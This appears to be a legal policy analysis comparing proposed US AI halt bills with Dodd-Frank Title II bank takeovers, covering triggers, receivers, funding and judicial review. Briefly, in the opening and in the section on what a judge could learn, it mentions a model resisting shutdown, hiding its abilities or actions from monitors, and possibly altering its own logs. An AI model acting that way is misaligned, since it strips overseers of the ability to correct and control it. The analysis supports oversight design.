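The secretary of homeland security could issue an order only after a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. Unintended behavior by a model qualifies if it kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. Some incidents qualify without causing harm, for example if a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, conceals its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

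The last of these is very broad if read literally, since AI models pursue unintended goals in small ways all the time. The requirement that any order be proportionate to the incident would have to be the main limit on the power. But a model that resists being shut down is a serious warning even if nobody has been hurt yet, and an investigator can establish that it resisted much more easily than anyone can predict a catastrophe.

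A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and records, tell users what is happening as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify this, for example by inspecting the site. The company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for violating an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it, although the company can ask for reconsideration and go to court.

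| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of commerce | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence |
| Trigger | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already occurred, with or without harm |
| Companies covered | Any that has trained or begun training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Those offering costly models to others, with at least $500 million in revenue from them |
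| What officials can stop | Training, internal use and release | Operation of the model and access to it; the listed actions do not include stopping training |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No stated limit |
| Duty to prepare for a shutdown | None in section 8 | Yes |
| Checking compliance | No inspection procedure in section 8 | Audit, inspection or other forensic review |
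| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $10 million a day per violation | $20 million a day |
| Criminal penalty | Up to 10 years in prison | None |

The two bills would complement each other fairly well, since one lets officials act before an incident and the other makes sure the switch works. But if Congress passed both as drafted, Homeland Security could not use its power against an imminent catastrophic risk, because the Kill Switch Act does not mention section 8. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence.

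Their prospects looked poor in the autumn. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The MONITOR Act in the Senate and the proposed ban on superintelligence are also halting measures, but neither depends on an emergency.

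### A stop order without a takeover

Section 8 provides no receiver, bridge company, funding or compensation. The owners would keep the company, and the managers who had built the dangerous model would carry out the order. The company would still have to pay its staff and data-center bills, possibly without the income from its best product. If it ran out of money, it would presumably go into ordinary bankruptcy.

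In banking terms, an emergency order would resemble a regulator's cease-and-desist order more than a seizure. That makes it quicker and cheaper to use, and probably easier to defend politically. But the government would depend on the halted company's cooperation for everything that followed, including guarding the weights and supporting customers whose work depended on the model. Title II rests on the opposite assumption, that the people in charge must be removed.

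## How does the government take over a financial company under Title II?

Congress set out the procedure for a Title II takeover in sections 5381 to 5394 of title 12 of the U.S. Code. No company has gone through it yet, so the main guides to how it would work are the statute and the FDIC's published plans.

### Which companies qualify

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for Title II cover companies organized under federal or state law that do mainly financial business. A bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) qualifies automatically, as does any nonbank financial company the Federal Reserve supervises. Others must earn at least 85 percent of their revenue from financial activities. Congress excluded Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, government bodies and the farm credit system. It also excluded insured banks, because the FDIC already had a procedure for them.

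A financial company becomes a "covered financial company" only when the Treasury secretary decides that it meets the conditions for a takeover, so there is no list in advance. The FDIC has concentrated its planning on the eight American banking groups that matter most to the world's financial system, but a large company of another kind could also qualify. State law governs how insurers are wound up, and the FDIC can go to state court to start the process only if the state's regulator has not done so within 60 days.

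The 85 percent test excludes AI developers from Title II. A developer that earned $40 billion a year, including $2 billion from a payments business, would get only 5 percent of its revenue from finance. Title II would not apply even if it went bankrupt and its unpaid debts threatened the banks that had lent to it.

### Two recommendations and a decision

Two agencies must recommend a takeover before the Treasury secretary can decide on one, a process the FDIC calls the "three keys." The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section specifies which two agencies for each kind of company.

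| Company | Who must recommend a takeover |
|---|---|
| Most financial companies | Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board |
| A securities broker or dealer, or a company whose largest US subsidiary is one | Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and two-thirds of the Securities and Exchange Commission, in consultation with the FDIC |
| An insurer, or a company whose largest US subsidiary is one | Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and the director of the Federal Insurance Office, in consultation with the FDIC |

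The fractions apply to the members serving at the time. When every seat is filled, a takeover of a banking group needs the votes of five of the Fed's seven governors and four of the FDIC's five directors. The agencies can begin the process on their own or at the secretary's request, but either can stop it by refusing. This check is weaker for insurers because the Federal Insurance Office is part of the Treasury.

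The written recommendation must explain how close the company is to default, how a default would affect the country's financial stability, and why bankruptcy would not be appropriate. It must also cover the chances of a private rescue, the effects on creditors and shareholders, the effects on poor and underserved communities, and what the FDIC should do with the company.

The secretary then consults the President and must make seven findings:

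- The company is in default or in danger of default.
- Its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm financial stability in the United States.
- No viable private alternative can prevent the default.
- The effects on creditors, shareholders and others in the market are appropriate, given the benefit to financial stability.
- A takeover would avoid or reduce the harm, taking into account its cost to the Treasury and whether it would encourage excessive risk-taking.
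- A regulator has ordered the company to convert any convertible debt that is subject to such an order.
- The company meets the definition of a financial company.

If all seven hold, the secretary must go ahead.

A company meets the definition of "default" if it has filed for bankruptcy or soon will, if losses have used up or are likely to use up nearly all its capital, or if it owes more than it owns or probably will. It also qualifies if it probably cannot pay its debts as they fall due, so officials could seize a company that was solvent on paper but had run out of cash. The definition would probably have covered Lehman Brothers on September 14, 2008, whether or not its assets were worth more than its debts. The collapse of the Barclays sale would have helped show that no private rescue was available.

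The FDIC says much would depend on whether the company had enough cash to pay for its own orderly bankruptcy. Waiting gives the company a chance to recover but uses up money that would make a takeover easier. The FDIC would like to take control late on a Friday afternoon, after American markets close and before the company has filed for bankruptcy. It believes the agencies can act as fast as necessary, and points out that they voted quickly on the systemic risk exception in early 2023, under similar rules. This is good evidence that the agencies can vote quickly but weaker evidence that the takeover itself would go as fast, because in 2023 the FDIC was dealing with failed banks, which it had handled thousands of times.

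If the company's directors consent, the secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver. If they refuse, the secretary must ask a federal court for permission, and the court has 24 hours to rule. Shareholders and creditors cannot hold directors liable for consenting in good faith.

The secretary must explain the decision to congressional leaders within 24 hours of appointing the FDIC as receiver. Within 60 days, the FDIC must report on the company's finances, the expected cost and the FDIC's plans, and publish the report online, except for confidential material. Congress's auditors also review the decision.

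### What the FDIC gains

Once appointed, the FDIC takes control much as it does at a failed bank, and can transfer assets and repudiate contracts just as freely. According to the U.S. Code, it can run the business, sell its assets, move them to a temporary bridge company or merge the company with another, although a merger may need a regulator's approval. Shareholders and creditors keep only their right to payment. If the secretary agrees, the FDIC can also make itself receiver of certain failing subsidiaries. But for a large banking group, the FDIC expects to take over only the parent company and keep the main subsidiaries open.

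The U.S. Code's *Mandatory terms and conditions for all orderly liquidation actions* requires the FDIC to remove the managers and directors responsible for the company's failure. The FDIC keeps a roster of vetted people who could replace them. Most other employees would stay because the FDIC needs their knowledge of the business.

The FDIC can also recover two years' pay from any senior executive or director who was substantially responsible for the failure. In a case of fraud, it can recover pay from any period. Pay includes bonuses, severance and profits from selling the company's shares. An executive who earned $3 million a year and made $20 million from share sales during those two years could have to return $26 million.

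Banning someone from the industry is harder. Under the U.S. Code's *Ban on certain activities by senior executives and directors*, regulators must show that the person broke a rule, followed an unsafe practice or breached a duty to the company. They must also show that the person benefited, that the conduct contributed to the failure, and that it involved dishonesty or a willful or continuing disregard for the company's safety. The minimum ban is two years. An executive who made honest but bad decisions could therefore lose two years' pay and still take a job at another bank.

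Every company put into receivership under Title II must be liquidated, although parts of its business can survive under new owners. The FDIC cannot use Title II to save the company or become a shareholder in it. The receivership can last up to three years, with two one-year extensions if the FDIC's chair certifies to Congress that they are necessary. After that, it can continue only to finish lawsuits. The FDIC expects the main work on a large banking group to take at least nine months.

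### Borrowing from the Treasury

A company that the FDIC has taken over still has to pay its bills, and private lenders may have just stopped lending to it. Congress therefore created the Orderly Liquidation Fund, which works as a line of credit from the Treasury. The Treasury secretary must accept a liquidation plan before the FDIC can draw on the fund.

The loans are deliberately expensive. The secretary must set the interest rate above what the government pays on its own bonds, by more than the usual gap between government and corporate rates. If government bonds yield 4 percent and corporate bonds 5.5 percent, the FDIC would pay more than 5.5 percent. This would give it a reason to repay quickly and to use private loans where it could.

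For the first 30 days, the FDIC can owe no more than 10 percent of the company's total assets, as shown in its latest accounts. After that, the cap is 90 percent of the fair value (roughly the current market value) of the assets available for repayment. The FDIC can move to the second cap sooner if it finishes valuing those assets. To borrow under that cap, it must also agree on a repayment schedule with the Treasury, and Congress must receive a copy.

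Suppose a company's latest accounts show $500 billion in assets. The FDIC could borrow up to $50 billion in the first 30 days. If it then finds that the assets are worth only $420 billion, and that $20 billion of them cannot be used for repayment, the new cap is 90 percent of the remaining $400 billion, or $360 billion. If the FDIC has already borrowed $50 billion and repaid none of it, it can borrow another $310 billion. Any guarantees it gives to private lenders also count toward the cap, at their expected cost.

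The FDIC could borrow the $360 billion, about half the size of TARP, for a single company without a new vote in Congress.

Secured lenders keep their claim to whatever the company pledged to them. From the remaining assets, the FDIC pays its own expenses first and then repays the government. Limited amounts of wages and benefit contributions owed to employees come next, followed by general creditors and then creditors who agreed to a lower rank. Senior executives and directors receive any pay they are owed only after all of these groups, and shareholders come last.

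If the FDIC borrowed the full $360 billion and the assets brought in only $340 billion, the unsecured creditors would get nothing, and the fund would still be short by $20 billion, plus interest and the FDIC's expenses. The FDIC considers any shortfall unlikely. To cover one, the FDIC would first take back certain extra payments it had made to favored creditors. It would then charge financial companies with at least $50 billion in assets and any nonbank companies under the Fed's supervision. Larger and riskier companies would pay higher rates.

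The FDIC must normally use these charges to repay the loans within five years, but it can take longer, with the secretary's approval, to avoid serious harm to the financial system. Under the statute, "Taxpayers shall bear no losses," but this depends on the surviving companies being able to pay, possibly soon after a crisis that has weakened them too.

### What an AI statute would have to fill in

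Neither of the two halt bills introduced in the House in July 2026 provides for a seizure, so working out how Title II would apply to a frontier AI developer requires some inference.

Drafters would first have to decide which companies to cover. Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill whose section 8 contains the emergency power, the Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If better methods cut the computing needed for a dangerous model from 2 × 10²⁶ operations to 4 × 10²⁵, a company could train it without coming under the law. An AI statute could instead follow Title II, which copes better with such changes because it covers a broad class of companies and leaves officials to judge the danger of a particular failure.

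Some AI laboratories belong to much larger companies. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, and seizing Alphabet to control DeepMind would also put a receiver in charge of Google Search, Gmail and YouTube. The statute would need to let officials take over only the AI business and any staff and computers it shares with the rest of the group.

Default could not be the trigger for taking over an AI developer, since a dangerous developer may be very profitable. But two other findings that the secretary must make before using Title II would carry over well. The first is that ordinary bankruptcy would do serious harm. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a finding that a halt order would not be enough, perhaps because the company had defied one or could no longer control its own systems. The second is that a takeover would reduce the harm. That would be hard to establish if the developer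 had already published the model's weights.

Officials would need early warning too. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the FRONTIER Act defines reportable incidents broadly, including a loss of control that harms nobody, but lets the government act only against large dangers. That seems reasonable for a power to seize a company. Bank regulators also collect far more reports of problems than they act on. A halt order harms the company much less than a seizure, so it could have a lower threshold.

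The choice of decision-makers is harder. Title II requires two agencies to agree before a cabinet secretary can take a company from its owners, while section 8 would let the secretary of commerce act alone. The bill would create an under secretary for AI security, but the secretary would appoint that official, who would therefore be a poor check. The bill's licensed auditors might be more independent. They would have access to a very large developer's unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from one of the bill's sponsors. However, they are private organizations that the developers hire, so their evidence could support a seizure but should probably not replace a vote by a public body.

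Requiring more approvals would take time, and an AI emergency might leave little of it. The extra approvals could still be worth requiring for a seizure, given the doubts about the government's motives in June 2026. One official could first order a provisional halt while the agencies considered whether to go further.

Drafters could copy many of the receiver's powers, but some would need changing. A Title II receiver must manage the company's assets to maximize their value. At an AI developer, the most valuable asset might be the dangerous model, and the highest offer might come from a buyer who wanted to run it. A statute for AI developers would have to prioritize containing the danger over maximizing value, and let the receiver lock away or even destroy the model's weights.

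To halt a frontier AI developer, the receiver would need passwords, security staff and engineers who understood the model, as well as legal control. If the developer rented its computers from a cloud company, the receiver would take over the rental contract but not the computers, so it might also need authority to instruct the cloud company. Removing managers could be a mistake if no one had done anything wrong and the people who built the model were best able to contain it.

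Funding would also work somewhat differently for a frontier AI developer. Under Title II's caps, a receiver could borrow $10 billion in the first month for a developer with $100 billion in assets. If half of that value depended on the model the government had stopped, the later cap would be 90 percent of the remaining $50 billion, or $45 billion. The government would be lending to a company whose income it had just cut off. Title II can also spread a shortfall over many large financial companies, but there are only a few frontier developers. If five of them had to cover $20 billion, each would pay an average of $4 billion. It might be fair to charge them some of this, since they would probably gain the halted company's customers.

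Finally, an AI statute would need a fixed term, published conditions for returning the company, and a new decision for each extension. Title II ends in liquidation, which makes sense for a failed company but would be extreme for a profitable developer whose engineers could fix the model in a month. Conservatorship, which kept Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac running, is the better precedent, but those conservatorships have gone on for well over a decade.

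### Stopping a company and taking it over

A halt order tells a company what to do and leaves its managers to do it. A seizure puts somebody else in charge.

| | Halt order | Seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the company | Its existing managers | A receiver or conservator |
| How officials learn what is happening | Company reports, audits and inspections | Direct access to records, systems and staff |
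| What makes people comply | Fines and, under the FRONTIER Act, possible prison terms | The power to give instructions and replace managers |
| Who pays the bills | The company | The company, with government loans if needed |
| Cost of a mistake | Lost sales and time | Those losses, and perhaps the departure of key staff |

For most dangers, the order seems to be the better tool. It needs no replacement managers or public money, and officials can lift it within days if they were wrong. Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 and restored them within three weeks, while the rest of its business continued. A receiver probably couldn't take over, learn the business and leave in that time.

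An order works badly when the company's managers won't or can't carry it out. They might hide a copy of the weights, keep using the model internally, or not know how to regain control of it. The AI Kill Switch Act, the other U.S. House bill, would let officials issue subpoenas and conduct inspections, but they would still be checking work done by people who might be misleading them. A receiver could order the staff to hand over the system logs and could dismiss anyone who refused.

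Financial law already combines the two approaches. The U.S. Code lets the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac order either company to end, reduce or change an activity that creates excessive risk. The regulator can also require the company to hold a new board election, which changes who is in charge but leaves the shareholders as owners. The Code also lets the regulator take control if a company materially fails to carry out an approved plan to rebuild its capital, among other grounds.

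An AI statute could follow the same path, starting with a halt order and allowing officials to replace the directors or seize the company if it failed to comply. But officials might discover the failure only after someone had copied the weights, so the statute could let them skip the order when they had strong evidence that the managers would evade it. That exception would have to be narrow, because a government that wanted control of a company could otherwise claim that its managers were untrustworthy.

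## Can a court check a seizure or halt order within hours?

An official who wants to take over a company because its managers are untrustworthy should have to convince somebody outside the administration. Normally that is a judge, but a lawsuit over a regulator's decision can easily take a year. Title II gives the judge 24 hours to rule before the takeover begins. Under the two House bills on halting AI, an order would take effect at once and a court would review it later.

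### One day in the district court

If the company's directors consent to a Title II takeover, no judge sees the case. If they refuse, section 5382 of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* sends the Treasury secretary to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., wherever the company has its headquarters. The case then runs as follows:

1. The secretary files a petition under seal, with the findings and the agencies' recommendation.
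2. The court notifies the company and holds a confidential hearing, where the company can oppose the petition.
3. The judge reviews two of the secretary's findings: that the company is in default or in danger of it, and that it meets the definition of a financial company. The only question is whether these findings were "arbitrary and capricious."
4. If they were not, the judge must authorize the takeover immediately. If they were, the judge must give written reasons, and the secretary can correct the petition and file it again at once.
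5. If 24 hours pass without a ruling, the law grants the petition automatically and the FDIC can start liquidating the company.

A judge applying the arbitrary-and-capricious standard asks whether officials considered the relevant facts and explained their decision sensibly, not whether the judge would have decided the same way. The judge cannot review the secretary's other five findings, including the one that justifies the whole power, that the company's failure would seriously harm the country's financial stability. A judge who thought the company was failing but that its failure would harm no one else would still have to let the takeover proceed.

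No court can suspend the takeover during an appeal. Directors can appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days, unless they consented to the takeover, and can then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Their other powers pass to the FDIC. Both courts must move quickly and can consider only the same two findings.

Anyone who recklessly discloses the secretary's decision, the petition or the court case could face a fine of up to $250,000, five years in prison, or both.

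### Is a one-day hearing constitutional?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property without "due process of law," which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. Emergencies are an exception, and in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947) the Supreme Court allowed regulators to seize a bank before a hearing, provided that one promptly followed. Scott (2012), in *Dodd-Frank*, notes that a national bank can still get a full hearing in a district court after its regulator seizes it. Title II offers only a very short hearing before the seizure and no full hearing afterwards.

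In Scott's hypothetical, the secretary files at the close of business. The company has until the next morning to read the agencies' documents and prepare its own valuations of thousands of securities, many of which rarely trade. That leaves the judge an afternoon. The judge can try to write a reasoned opinion in a couple of hours, decide that nothing backed by so much paperwork could be arbitrary, or let the deadline pass at five. Scott thinks an appeal would not help much, because the higher courts would have the same thin record and the FDIC would already be selling the company.

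His example assumes a dispute over what the company's assets are worth, which is the hardest kind of case to settle quickly. But Title II also covers a company that has run out of cash, and a judge could probably have established in an afternoon that Lehman Brothers could not pay its lenders the next day.

The legal scholar Thomas Merrill made a similar complaint to Congress in *Constitutional Problems Associated with Dodd-Frank Title II*. He objects that only the company learns of the petition, while its employees, creditors and trading partners don't find out until it is too late to oppose it. He could not imagine the Supreme Court accepting this. He also says there is no chance to contest the decision afterwards, which is slightly unfair to the statute because the directors can appeal. The creditors cannot, though, and they may have more at stake.

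Merrill also thinks Title II violates Article III of the Constitution, which gives judicial power to the courts. In his view, Congress has in effect told judges to rubber-stamp the secretary's decision. In *Miller v. French* (2000), the Supreme Court left open the related question of whether a deadline could be too short for a meaningful hearing. Finally, Merrill sees a First Amendment problem in threatening people with prison for telling the truth about a civil case the government has brought against them. He calls this gag rule unprecedented.

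Merrill himself gives the best defense of the procedure. An ordinary trial would be slow and public, and news of it would start the panic that Title II exists to prevent. That is a good reason to keep the case secret for a night or a weekend, but it doesn't justify denying everyone a full hearing the following month, when the FDIC already controls the company and secrecy is no longer needed.

He proposes returning to the version of the law the House first passed. The government would appoint the FDIC without asking a judge, and anyone affected could then challenge the appointment in court, with no limit on the issues or the time. He concedes that judges would hesitate to undo a takeover already under way, but expects the prospect of a full review to make officials more careful.

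### Too early to sue

Eleven states tried to get a ruling on these questions in advance. Their pension funds held bonds issued by large financial companies. Title II lets the FDIC pay some creditors more than others of the same rank if this increases the value of the company's assets or reduces losses. The states argued that this violated due process and the constitutional requirement of uniform bankruptcy laws, and that Congress had delegated too much power.

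In *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Lew* (2015), the D.C. Circuit answered none of these questions because the states challenging the liquidation authority had sued too early. A plaintiff in federal court needs an injury of its own and a dispute far enough along for a judge to decide. The states would lose money only if the government liquidated a company whose bonds they held and then treated them worse than similar creditors, and they had not shown that this risk had already made their bonds worth less. The government acknowledged that if such a liquidation happened, the states could try to raise their constitutional arguments then.

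The first real test of Title II will probably come during a financial crisis. Merrill warned about this, because anyone who wanted to stop a takeover would have an incentive to raise every available constitutional objection.

AI developers might get a court ruling on some points earlier. In the same decision, the D.C. Circuit let a small Texas bank challenge the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because the bureau's rules already applied to the bank and cost it money. By that reasoning, a developer could probably challenge a duty to build shutdown controls as soon as the rules took effect. The developer might still have to wait for an actual order before challenging the emergency power.

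### How MetLife won

A company can win a case under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, as the insurer MetLife did in 2016. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators created by Dodd-Frank, had voted 9–1 to put MetLife under Federal Reserve supervision, reasoning that financial distress at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Collyer (2016) accepted that the standard was highly deferential but noted that it was "not toothless," and struck down the decision.

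In its published guidance on such decisions, the council had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. It skipped this step for MetLife and insisted that its policy had never changed. It also assumed that the damage to the economy would be severe without estimating anyone's losses, and it declined to subtract $48.7 billion of exposures covered by collateral. It refused to consider what the decision would cost MetLife.

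MetLife had given the council more than 21,000 pages of material before the vote. It sued on January 13, 2015, and won on March 30, 2016, according to *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supported the company. The case took 442 days, compared with one day under Title II.

A Title II judge also could not have corrected the council's mistakes about damage to the economy, because such a judge cannot review the finding on financial stability. But Collyer found the most important errors by comparing the council's decision with its own guidance. A judge might manage that in a day, but only if officials had published their tests beforehand.

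### Stricter judges or clearer laws?

Two essays in the *Virginia Law Review Online* disagree about how far to rely on courts. Both respond to *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's interpretation of a law merely because the law is ambiguous. The ruling matters for emergency powers because the laws that grant them are full of ambiguous phrases.

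Saffarini (2025), in *Judicial Review of Emergency Powers in Banking and Financial Regulation*, welcomes the change. He argues that since 2008 regulators have used emergency powers when there was no real emergency, which encourages banks to take risks because they expect a rescue. If regulators thought they might lose in court, they would save these powers for genuine crises.

Menon (2026), in *Clarity Before Crisis*, replies that courts are too slow and know too little about markets to supervise a panic, when money can vanish within hours. Regulators who fear losing in court might wait too long, or choose a weaker measure because its legal basis is safer. Judges have also become suspicious of any agency action with vast economic consequences unless Congress has clearly authorized it. Almost any serious financial rescue has such consequences, whether or not the emergency is real.

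Menon wants Congress to define emergencies more precisely. The Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster relief, lists hurricanes, earthquakes, droughts and other natural catastrophes. The Defense Production Act requires the president to make four findings, including that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, before controlling its civilian distribution. Menon admits that precise laws would give regulators somewhat less flexibility, but thinks regulators would act more confidently under them.

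The disaster law is not a very good model. Besides listing catastrophes, it requires damage "of sufficient severity and magnitude," which is about as vague as anything in financial law. Natural disasters are also easier to list in advance than financial panics. A legislator listing financial emergencies before 2008 would probably have left out a run on money market funds, and a list of AI dangers written now could easily miss one too.

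Still, Menon is right that a clear trigger makes a judge's work easier, especially when the judge has only a day. Saffarini's stricter courts would therefore work better with Menon's clearer laws. *Loper Bright* would probably matter less in a dispute over an AI model than in one over a bank rescue. A judge would decide independently what "imminent" means in the FRONTIER Act, but whether a particular model is dangerous is mostly a question of fact, and judges still tend to defer on those.

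### Three timetables

Two U.S. House of Representatives bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, direct a company to the official who issued the order before they mention a court. The FRONTIER Act covers imminent catastrophic risks, and the AI Kill Switch Act covers incidents.

| | Title II | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company objects | Opposes the petition in court | Asks the secretary for a hearing within 10 days | Asks the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours |
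| Deadline for a decision | 24 hours | 30 days | Five days |
| If the deadline passes | The takeover goes ahead | The provisional order still lapses 45 days after delivery | The order stands |
| First court | District court in Washington, before the takeover | The same court, but only after a final order | D.C. Circuit, if the company files within 60 days of the order |
| Deadline for that court | 24 hours | None, but it must set a schedule within 10 days | None |
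| Can a court suspend the order? | No | Yes, if it is a final order | The bill has no rule on this |

Suppose the secretary of commerce delivers a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act on March 1, and the developer asks for a hearing the next day. The secretary has until April 1 to decide. If the secretary decides that day, the provisional order lapses on April 8 unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one. Only then can the developer bring an ordinary court challenge, so it could wait more than five weeks to reach a judge.

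A secretary who let the provisional order lapse might never have to defend it in court. Under section 8, a halt as short as the nineteen-day one in June 2026 could begin and end before any court had the power to review it on ordinary grounds.

The hearing would improve on what happened in June, when Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. The secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. But the secretary would also decide the outcome, and could choose the hearing officer.

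A developer can reach a court sooner only by bringing a claim the bill preserves, namely that section 8 itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. This wording might not cover a claim that officials used a particular order to punish a company for its public statements. Given the doubts about the government's motives in June, a developer might well want to bring such a claim, and Congress should make clear that it can.

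After the secretary of homeland security issued an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would have two days to ask for reconsideration and would get an answer within five days of asking. It would have 60 days from the order to go to the D.C. Circuit. It apparently would not have to ask for reconsideration first, so it might get to court on the day the order was issued.

Review by an appeals court is less useful than it sounds, because the court normally works from the agency's written record and hears no witnesses. The bill requires a report to Congress but does not require the secretary to give the company written reasons. It also sets no standard for the court to apply, so general administrative law would presumably supply one.

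### Is there anything to keep secret?

Title II keeps the court case secret from depositors and lenders but not from the company. That makes sense for a bank, because depositors and lenders could start a run. An AI developer's customers have no deposits to withdraw. The closest thing to a run would be a rush to get as much out of the model as possible before it went offline.

An AI halt may need to be kept secret mainly from the developer's own employees, who could copy the weights or delete records before the order arrived. A judge could keep it secret by hearing only the government at first, as judges do when they issue search warrants. Most of the secrecy could end once the developer had the order and officials had secured the weights.

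Some details, such as instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, would have to stay secret for longer. Courts can protect them without keeping the whole case secret. Collyer's opinion in the MetLife case was under seal for about a week after the ruling (Lambert, 2016, *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*), but the outcome was public. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would publish final orders with sensitive passages removed, while provisional orders would go to congressional committees within three days.

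A gag rule like Title II's would do real damage if applied to a frontier AI developer. Customers need to know that a model is about to stop working, and outside researchers may be able to test the government's claims about it. Under such a rule, Anthropic might have committed a crime in June when it publicly compared Fable with rival models.

### What a judge could learn about a model in a day

A court could check some of the facts fairly easily. Company records should show whether a model exceeded the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. System logs might show whether it resisted an instruction to shut down, although an expert would have to confirm that nobody, including the model, had altered them. If the developer argued that rival models could do the same thing, an expert could give them the same prompts and report the results the same day.

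The judge could also check whether officials had followed their own methods, as Collyer did. Before issuing a final order under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to apply any relevant methods the department had published and attach the resulting technical assessment. But a provisional order needs no assessment, and section 8 does not require the department to publish any methods. If it published none, the judge would have less to check the order against.

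No judge could work out in a day whether a model was likely to contribute to more than 50 deaths. Specialists might need weeks of tests to find out how much the model would help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and they could still disagree about the results. Even if testers got no dangerous help from the model, that would not prove it couldn't give any. Valuing a failing bank is also hard, but accountants have established methods for it. Most judges would probably defer to confident officials who submitted a lot of technical evidence.

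A one-day ruling should therefore decide only whether a short halt can continue until a full hearing. Federal judges already issue temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side, which normally last no more than 14 days. A similar limit would suit an AI halt much better than the five weeks or more that a developer could wait under the FRONTIER Act. At the full hearing, the judge could hear witnesses from both sides and appoint an independent expert.

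Merrill's plan to act first and hold the full hearing afterwards would work better for a halt than for the takeovers he had in mind. A court can reverse a halt, as long as the developer has kept the model and can afford to wait. A seizure would be much harder to undo, because engineers and customers who had left might not come back. It would therefore be worth getting a judge's approval before a seizure, even if the judge had only a day to decide.

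## How can safe operations continue after a company is seized?

A takeover can ruin a healthy business within days if its customers and engineers leave. To prevent this, the FDIC can set up a temporary company, called a bridge, and move the useful parts of the failed company into it, ideally over a weekend. An AI developer might need a similar bridge if hospitals relied on one of its models while another was dangerous.

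### A new company by Monday

Under section 5390(h) of the U.S. Code, the FDIC creates a bridge financial company by granting it a charter. The FDIC sets the terms, appoints the board, and can let the company operate without capital. The bridge company pays no federal, state or local taxes. It isn't a government agency, and its employees aren't federal employees.

The FDIC chooses what to move into the bridge company without needing anyone's consent, and it can move more later. But the debts it moves can't exceed the assets it moves, and the bridge can't take on anything the failed company owed its shareholders as owners. Whatever the FDIC doesn't move stays with the receiver. If the bridge takes over a lawsuit, it can have a court pause the case for up to 45 days.

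A bridge company can last two years, and the FDIC can extend this by one year up to three times. Its bridge status ends sooner if it merges with an ordinary company or if a private buyer takes at least 80 percent of its shares. The FDIC can also choose to end that status after selling a smaller majority of the shares. If nobody has bought the company when the time runs out, the FDIC must dissolve it.

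### Only the parent fails

The companies in a large banking group often share staff, funding and computers, so closing one can disrupt the rest. The FDIC therefore plans to put only the parent company into receivership, a strategy known as single point of entry. The bank, the securities dealer and the other main subsidiaries stay open under a new owner, the bridge company. The claims of the parent's shareholders and bondholders stay in the receivership and absorb the losses.

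This works only if the parent owes enough to investors who can wait for their money. Under a rule that took effect in 2017, the parents of the largest American banking groups must maintain a minimum amount of long-term debt for this purpose. The rule also restricts their short-term borrowing and derivatives.

Suppose a parent company owns one bank, has lent it $50 billion, and holds $10 billion in cash. The parent owes its bondholders $70 billion. The bank then loses $55 billion on bad loans.

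| $ billions | Before the loss | After the loss | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's assets | 1,000 | 945 | 945 |
| Bank's debts to depositors and other outsiders | 890 | 890 | 890 |
| Bank's debt to its parent | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Bank's capital (assets minus debts) | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Assets of the parent, later the bridge | 120 | 65 | 65 |
| Bonds owed by the parent, later the bridge | 70 | 70 | 0 |

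The loss makes the parent insolvent, with $65 billion in assets and $70 billion in debts. The FDIC moves the assets to a bridge company and leaves the bonds in the receivership. The bridge company then forgives the $50 billion that the bank owes it, which raises the bank's capital from $5 billion to $55 billion. The bank opens on Monday with no losses to its depositors.

The bondholders now have a claim on a business worth $65 billion. The FDIC expects to settle such claims by giving bondholders shares and new bonds in the company that succeeds the bridge. In this case the bondholders lose $5 billion, before the costs of the takeover, and the old shareholders lose their entire $50 billion. This is a bail-in, which covers a failed company's losses by writing down its debts or turning them into shares.

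The plan might fail if the loss were larger. If the bank lost $100 billion, it would have only $20 billion of capital even after the bridge had forgiven the loan and handed over all its cash. Wilmarth argues in *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* that the parent's investors couldn't supply enough money and that taxpayers might still subsidize a bailout. Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, acknowledged that until the agency has successfully handled the failure of a large American banking group, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done," according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024).

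### Holding contracts in place

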